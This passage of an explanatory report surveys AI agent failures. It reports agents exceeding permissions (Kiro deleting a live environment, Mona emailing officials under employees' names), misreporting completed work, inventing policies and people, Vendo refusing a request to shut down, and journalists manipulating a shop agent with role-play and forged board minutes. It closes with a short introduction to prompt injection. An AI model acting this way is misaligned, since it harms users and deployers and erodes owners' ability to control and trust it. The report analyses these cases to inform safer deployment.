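In all three collections, the largest category is an agent failing to stay within what the user had asked for or allowed. Agents broke instructions in 40% of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents and 38% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. In 261 of Wang and colleagues' incidents, also 38%, the system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated.

The percentages are probably similar by coincidence. Wang and colleagues' category includes an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photo, which has little in common with ignoring a ban on changing files. The rankings are more informative, because similar problems came first in three quite different sources.

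Both coding studies also found that agents often misreport their own work, so someone should check the result rather than the agent's summary. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that coding tools back every claim of completion with evidence, such as a list of changed files or the output of commands the agent ran.

The studies report very different rates of severe harm. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 27% of their incidents critical, while Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in 0.07% of episodes. The two scales are not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from what people choose to report. A developer may well file an issue when an agent wipes out three weeks of work, but after a minor mistake, such as using the wrong color, the developer just tells the agent to try again, and the complaint stays in the session log.

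### Why incident counts are not failure rates

To calculate a failure rate, you need to know how many times an agent could have failed. GitHub issues and press reports record failures but not the total number of sessions, so they can't show which tools fail most often. For example, if one coding tool has 500 reported failures in 10 million sessions and another has 50 in 100,000, the second fails ten times as often despite having a tenth as many reports.

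Claude Code accounts for a large share of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, which they attribute to its popularity and active issue tracker. Their data is not enough to conclude that it is more dangerous than other agents. Failures that customers report through private support may not appear in the data at all. The number of failure labels per month rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but the reports are not enough to tell whether agents got worse or more people were using them.

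Collections based on press reports have other gaps. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records that their search had skipped and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of the relevant cases in the two databases. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six were in both databases, so many others are probably in neither. Failures that companies deal with internally rarely become public.

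The same limits apply to Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the number because it sells security tools for controlling agents.

Tang and colleagues do report rates, of about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages in code editors and 5 per 100 on the command line. But these rates count only visible objections, and developers who delegate a large job and read less of the output will object less often, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

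Researchers can calculate a true failure rate from a benchmark because they record every run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,794 runs of coding agents on a fixed set of command-line tasks, and 1,184 of the runs (66%) failed. The models were mostly from 2025 and the tasks were chosen as a test, so a company should not expect the same failure rate in its own work.

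The timing of the errors may be more useful to a deployer. By step 7, half of the failed runs had made their decisive error, and by about step 12, half had passed the point after which no agent recovered. It took until around step 16 for half of them to show any outward sign of trouble. A person who steps in only when something looks wrong will therefore often be too late to save the run, and an agent working on a production system may already have caused damage.

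Companies can calculate their own failure rates if they log every run, including the successful ones. For each run, they would need to record the task, what the agent had permission to change and whether anyone had to repair the result. A software team could then compare failure rates for bug fixing and documentation, which is impossible with public reports alone.

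## Amazon's outages and the dispute over AI's part

Amazon reviews its outages in detail but keeps the reviews internal. AI tools reportedly contributed to an outage in its cloud business in December 2025 and to others in its online shop in March 2026. Public information about these outages comes from leaked documents, anonymous employees and the company's replies. Amazon is both a developer and a deployer, because it sells its coding agent, Kiro, and wants its own engineers to use it.

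### The Cost Explorer outage in December 2025

Cost Explorer is a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. In mid-December 2025, it stopped working in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, to make. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

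Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro deleted and rebuilt a production environment through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building environments from templates. An environment is the set of servers and settings that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is a common way to repair a test copy, because a template describes everything in it and nobody depends on it during the rebuild. When the service is live, customers lose it until the rebuild is finished.

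Amazon published a rebuttal within a day or so, attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

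These accounts differ mainly over what to call the cause. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length, and 13 hours without a spending tool may well have mattered little to customers.

The two sides also disagree about whether a second incident affected AWS. Several employees told the Financial Times about an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

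### How inherited permissions get around a second sign-off

A change to a live AWS system normally needed a second person's approval. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers could make changes without that approval.

A system can enforce a two-person rule by rejecting a change until a second account approves it. The rule can also be a custom, in which engineers ask a colleague even though their accounts would let them go ahead alone. If an engineer's role grants too many permissions, the rule becomes a custom for that engineer, usually without anyone noticing. The engineer may still ask a colleague before deleting anything important, but an agent using the same login has all of the engineer's permissions and doesn't necessarily follow the custom.

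Kiro's own authorisation request does not replace the colleague, because the engineer who gave Kiro the task is the one who answers it. It is unclear whether anyone saw such a request in December. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that they had switched the requests off or approved a whole class of actions in advance. If an engineer approved the deletion, Amazon would need to make the requests clearer. If the requests were off, administrators would need to stop engineers from switching them off on live systems.

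After the incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access and trained its staff. Amazon has not explained how the review works. A reviewer who had to approve each change could have seen the planned deletion and stopped it. But if reviewers only approve an engineer's request to log in, an agent could still do anything the engineer's role allows for the rest of the session.

AWS could also apply least privilege by giving each agent its own account with fewer permissions than the engineer has. The logs would then show whether the engineer or the agent made each change, which is hard to tell when they share a login.

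### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in a week. In the worst, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 22,000 people complained on the tracking site Downdetector, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had affected many systems or customers. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for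 which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times had seen both versions. CNBC also saw internal documents and reported the deletion, according to Fortune. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the reference was an embarrassing finding or a mistake that somebody corrected.

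Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and says its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

That description is hard to accept in full, because the advice came from an AI tool. Amazon has a point, though, since the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the old page directly. An AI summary adds its own risk if it omits the page's date or a warning at the top, which a person looking at the page could have noticed. Amazon's reply and the original note could both be accurate, because the reply covers only that week's incidents, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025.

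The rules that followed are also in dispute. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

A broader measure may explain part of the contradiction. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Engineers must document their changes to these systems and get two reviews before releasing them. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that the reset was meant to put "controlled friction" into changes in high-impact areas. As reported, the rules apply to systems based on their importance,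 whether or not an engineer used AI. That would be consistent with Amazon's denial, but it wouldn't explain the sentence about senior engineers in Treadwell's note.

### Was it the AI or the human?

Cost Explorer would probably have kept running in December if Kiro had proposed a smaller repair. It would also have kept running if the engineer's role had lacked permission for the deletion, or if a colleague had read the plan and rejected it. The outage depended on all three conditions, so attributing it to the AI alone or the human alone leaves out part of the cause.

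| | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Amazon's shop, March 2026 | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act that set off the outage | Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment | An engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool | Testing agents on live-like systems; showing the source and date of any advice |
| The permission that allowed it | The engineer's role was too broad, and Kiro shared it | One engineer's error could spread across systems | Narrower roles; releasing changes to a few servers first |
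| The organisation's decision | Engineers could let an agent work without a second person | Staff used AI in new ways before safeguards were settled | Review rules, enough reviewers, slower adoption |

An organisation that accepts only one of these explanations will fix only part of the problem. If Amazon had treated the December outage purely as an engineer's error, it could have retrained the engineer and left the broad role in place for the next agent. If it had blamed only the AI, it might have replaced the model, but the new one would have had the same permissions. Amazon's response was broader than its public explanation, since peer review for production access applies to everyone. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with blaming user error. That criticism is a little unfair, because companies often change their systems after somebody makes a mistake, but the response does show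 that Amazon saw more to fix than one person's conduct.

Amazon's strongest argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool". Broad permissions do carry this risk with any tool. In October 2025, a much larger AWS outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and the company traced it to a bug in ordinary automation software, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes. But an error that can occur without AI may still be more likely with it. If an agent makes more changes per day than a person, or deletes environments more readily, giving it the same broad permissions is more dangerous. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it published no failure rates that would let outsiders check this.

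Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of engineers to use Kiro every week and tracked whether they did. That target gives engineers a reason to let Kiro work alone on jobs that would be safer to do by hand, but nobody has shown that this happened in December.

Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells agents to its cloud customers, so it could lose business over a story about its own agent deleting a live system. The employees who spoke to reporters did so anonymously, and the company had cut about 30,000 jobs between October and January. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticises AWS, argues that Amazon credits AI for its productivity but blames humans for its outages. He also says he sees nothing unusual in the number or severity of the outages.

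### The deleted season of a Swedish television show

A similar dispute arose in Sweden in October 2026, with even less public evidence. The broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to some time in 2027 because the edited episodes were gone. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Aftonbladet estimated that several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

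TV4's explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster first cited a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an "independently acting" agent was involved. In the afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "and not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

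"Human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the files by hand or that an employee gave an agent too much access. In the second case, TV4 and Aftonbladet's sources might be describing the same event. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, so the case should not count as a confirmed agent failure. Nobody disputes that the raw footage survived or that Mastiff's backup failed. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it.

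### More code than people can review

Amazon's new rules all require someone to read more changes, and Quinn points out that the company has been laying off the people who would do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to review when agents write most of the code. The study followed 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main version.

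The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, its developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a pull request also rose from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
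|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Based on the shares multiplied by the growth in volume, people looked at more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person looked at grew roughly ninefold. Most of the extra human work went into approvals without comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the lack of comment is only a rough sign of less attention.

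The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. It should have risen if hurried reviews had let through a lot of faulty code. After merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after merging other pull requests. However, they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The lower merge rate could mean that reviewers rejected more poor work, or that developers abandoned more experiments because code had become easy to produce.

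He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage. Their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be difficult to maintain. The changes labelled as AI may also be safer ones. The measures are not suited to catching rare disasters, because among the study's 196,212 pull requests, a single one that took a shop offline for six hours would barely change the revert rate.

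Review became slower where people commented in detail. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. This 90% mark peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed mainly by sending more changes through AI review and automatic approval. It is also unusually enthusiastic about AI and sets no limits on spending for the tools, so other companies may see smaller effects.

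He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review and keeping track of code that no person has read. This decision is better based on a change's possible consequences than on who wrote it. An agent's spelling correction on a help page can skip review, but a senior engineer's change to the payment system should not. Amazon's reported focus on 335 critical systems follows the same logic. But code review covers only changes submitted as code. An agent that deletes an environment directly, as Kiro reportedly did, may never open a pull request.

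### Why a second AI reviewer may miss the same mistake

Using one agent to check another is inexpensive, and it helps most when the two make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1%. But if the second reviewer misses half of the dangerous changes that the first missed, the pair misses 5%. In general, the pair's miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the changes the first missed. A vendor's accuracy figure for a single reviewer doesn't measure that second rate.

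Shared context is one reason a second agent may miss the first one's mistake. If an outdated wiki page lists a server as unused, an agent that reads the page may propose deleting the server. A second agent that receives the proposal, the explanation and the same page may approve the deletion because all three agree. Its reasoning could be flawless even if the server is still handling customers' orders. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "correlated review" in *Loop Engineering* and point out that calling an agent a reviewer does not give it independent evidence.

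Pang and colleagues propose checking a claim against a source that did not produce it. In this example, the reviewer would check the server's current traffic instead of relying on the wiki. They learned this from their own product, a design tool called MewDesign, when a deployment service accepted a request before the running software had changed. They now check which version is running. They also tie each human approval to an exact version of the code, so an agent cannot obtain approval and then add another change. The evidence is thin, since only five pull requests reached the stage that required approval and the study had no comparison group. It shows that the method can work at one company but doesn't measure how many mistakes it prevents.

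Scientific publishing offers some evidence that AI reviewers resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. This suggests that an AI reviewer adds more to a human review than to another AI review.

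The comparison has limits for software because it concerns reviews of papers rather than code, and reviewers who make the same criticisms don't necessarily miss the same faults. Some of the overlap may be harmless, since two reviewers will also agree when both find an obvious error. A company can measure how often its reviewers miss the same faults by planting known faults in test changes and counting how many get past each reviewer alone and how many get past both. Some of the planted faults should come from wrong documentation, since two agents that read the same documents are especially likely to both miss them.

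## Agents that run a shop and answer customers

Unlike a coding agent, which works mostly with files and error messages, an agent that sells goods or answers customers deals with people, some of whom gain when it makes a mistake. The most detailed public record of such an agent comes from Project Vend. In this experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

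### A shop that lost money

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Its manager was an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes part of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on the chat service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius also had an email tool for ordering stock and asking for physical help. The emails went only to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler and had its staff fill the refrigerator.

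In June 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had lost money and that the company would not hire Claudius to run it. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful items. It was much worse at setting prices. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It sold many of them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online.

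Claudius also invented details. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode.

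Discounts were a more ordinary problem. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, a 25% discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the flaw, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

### What changed in the second phase

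Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, track orders in a customer database, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person was involved in every purchase.

Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure that required the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were more realistic.

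Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was not much of a check on Claudius. An agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

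It is hard to tell how much any single change helped, because Anthropic made many at once and the shop's customers, who were employees, had by then grown tired of pressing for discounts.

Some of the remaining errors would not have shown up in the accounts until much later. An employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay, $10 an hour, was well below California's minimum wage.

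### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. The first version again used Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined.

One reporter, Katherine Long, took more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

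According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. A PlayStation costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit did not work, but neither account explains which.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. This version refused to cut prices until Long produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. The minutes suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed them on to Seymour, who accepted them, and everything was free again.

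A similar setup had made money in Anthropic's own offices, so a pilot with friendly customers is poor evidence of how an agent will handle hostile ones. The newsroom was an extreme case because the journalists were trying to make the agent fail and risked nothing. Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the one it sells to customers.

### Why small concessions accumulate

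Anthropic suspects that many of these errors come from training models to be helpful, and compares the agents to a friend who wants to be nice. Agreeing is harmless when someone asks a chatbot to shorten an email, but a customer is the other party to a sale, so a shop agent that readily agrees gives away its owner's money. Anthropic has not tested this explanation, for example by running the same shop with a model trained to bargain.

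Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A customer who fails to get a discount can try again without penalty, while one success may change the price for everyone. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, 70 people making five attempts each would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.99³⁵⁰) of at least one success. In practice, colleagues copy whatever works, so later attempts may succeed more often.

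Earlier concessions also make later ones easier to get. In the first phase, customers used discounts Claudius had given others to get it to lower prices it had already quoted them. In a long conversation, the model generates each reply from text that includes its previous concessions. Anthropic and Andon Labs think the newsroom agent may have lost track of its goals and rules because so much text had accumulated.

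The forged minutes worked partly because of the agent's helpfulness, but also because it had no reliable way to tell from a PDF alone whether the board had really met. An agent that rejected all such documents would also reject real instructions from its owner. As in the PocketOS case, a technical restriction would be more dependable than the agent's judgment. The checkout software could refuse any price below cost, and changes to company policy could be blocked unless they come from the owner's account.

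### Whether 2026 models do better

Newer agents probably run a vending machine better than Claudius did in early 2025, but there is little public evidence. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could do much better than the current agent in Anthropic's office. Petersson gave no sales or profit figures, and his company runs the machine.

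Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery stating that a request was officially approved. This is weak evidence of progress since the newsroom trial, because Petersson's comments suggest that the letter was meant to obtain illegal goods, which Claudius had also refused in 2025. Vendo might still accept a forged reason to give away legal goods such as crisps.

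Vendo did worse with many orders at once. It lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. That may be the right response to a prankster, but the owner needs a way to stop the agent even if it refuses.

Andon Labs has also moved on to larger businesses, and in April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card, and that the lease costs $7,500 a month. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired two people but failed to schedule either of them for the opening weekend,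 and that one came in at the last minute.

The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). New shops often lose money, so the loss is weak evidence of Luna's ability. The estimate that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even is doubtful. Rent takes about half of that, which leaves about $250 for two full-time workers and the stock. The estimate makes sense only if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods.

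Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that an agent called Mona at Andon's café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. These mistakes cost little, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a more serious one, in which Mona emailed alcohol licensing officials under the names of Andon employees to get faster replies. After Andon told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

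Petersson told Fortune that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. He also accepts that agents do better in simpler businesses. Andon Labs employs the workers, guarantees their pay, signed the San Francisco lease and helped with permits, so the claim that these businesses have no human decision-makers needs some qualification. The newsroom trial tested an older and a newer model with the same customers, but both dated from 2025, and Anthropic added Seymour Cash along with the newer one. Vendo, Luna and Mona each did a different job from Claudius, so their results don't show how much the models have improved.

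### When both sides use agents

Testing one agent at a time cannot show what happens when many agents trade with one another. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. Each customer had an agent that could search for businesses, ask questions and pay, and each business had an agent that answered and proposed orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all invented. The researchers ran every experiment five times.

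They measured a customer's benefit as

*U = V × F − P*

where *V* is what the customer's request is worth, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets the right meal for $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $18 for a meal without one of the requested dishes loses $18.

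When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse with an ordinary search tool, but the commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring requirements such as parking.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than this. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

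All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made response speed 10 to 30 times more advantageous than quality. Testing a single restaurant's agent would miss this problem, because the agent could answer every question correctly and offer a fair price but still lose the sale to a worse restaurant that answered sooner. In a real market, restaurants would have a reason to invest in faster agents instead of better food. The experiment used 2025 models in an artificial market, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

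In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

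The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Their fairness ratings matched the others', and of the 28 people who used Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A company that buys supplies through a cheap agent could overpay on every order without any single price looking wrong. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the more expensive model, and all the participants were its employees. A company can check for this by comparing the prices its agent pays with those its human buyers get.

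### Invented policies at Cursor and Air Canada

A customer-service agent can cause losses without buying or selling anything. In April 2025, Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS later used, was logging some users out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system called "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, though no such policy existed. The reply spread on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and several users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

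Michael Truell, who co-founded Cursor's developer, Anysphere, apologised publicly and wrote that customers could use several machines. He attributed the logouts to a change intended to improve login security. The company refunded the user and said it would label AI replies to support emails. Labels help customers decide how much to trust an answer but don't make it correct. Sam's reply also presented a fault as intended behaviour, which gives customers a reason to stop reporting it. A safer support agent would quote the written policy it relied on and pass the question to a person if it could not find one.

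Air Canada had to pay for a similar mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But under the policy on a page linked in that answer, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online.

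In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt lost money because he reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The airline argued that it was not responsible for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the company was responsible for everything on its website. It reasoned that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

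Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot was also not an agent in the sense used here, because it only gave information, but the decision's reasoning applies at least as strongly to a system that can issue refunds itself. But it would not protect everyone who gets a favourable answer from an agent. A journalist who forges board minutes to get free goods can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the agent's consent.

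### Who pays for the damage

The same question arises about physical harm at the Stockholm café. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, Emrah Karakaya, an associate professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The agent cannot own money or be sued, so an injured customer would almost certainly seek compensation from the company that runs the café.

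Whether that company can pass the cost on to the agent's developer depends largely on their contract. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits and lost data. If a company pays $6,000 a year for an agent that causes a $200,000 loss, such a cap leaves it to bear at least $194,000, even if it can prove the developer was at fault. Some courts set caps aside in cases of gross negligence, and a large customer may negotiate a higher cap. Wang and colleagues found that agents also harm people who have never used them. The cap normally binds only the parties to the contract, so those people may still be able to sue the deployer, the developer or both.

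Insurance may not fill the gap. Standard US general liability policies cover injury and damage to physical property, but they usually do not count electronic data as physical property. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add them, so companies with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

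Cyber insurance is more likely to pay for a deleted database, but many policies focus on attacks and unauthorised access, so they may not cover an agent that deletes data with a valid credential. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, and a deployer should ask the insurer in writing whether an agent's action counts as one. If a support agent invents a company policy, the relevant insurance is usually professional liability cover, which pays for financial losses caused by wrong advice or faulty services. Some insurers have proposed AI exclusions for that cover too.

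The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

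The directive does not cover a business's own lost data. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for destroyed or corrupted data only if it was not used for professional purposes. According to the directive's recitals, this also excludes data used for both work and private life. PocketOS could not have used these rules to recover the cost of its deleted reservations, even if it had been a European company and the rules had already applied. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's overpriced ticket.

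By contrast, someone whose family photos a defective agent destroys could have a claim, unless a free backup makes the loss easy to repair. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so a European business that loses its own records still has to rely on its contract, its insurance and its country's ordinary liability law.

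## Hidden instructions in business documents and email

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in text that someone else's agent will read. The outsider doesn't have to argue with the agent directly, as the journalists who forged board minutes did with the shop's agent. The employee who gave the agent its task may never notice the planted text, because agents also read text that people rarely look at, such as comments in a file.

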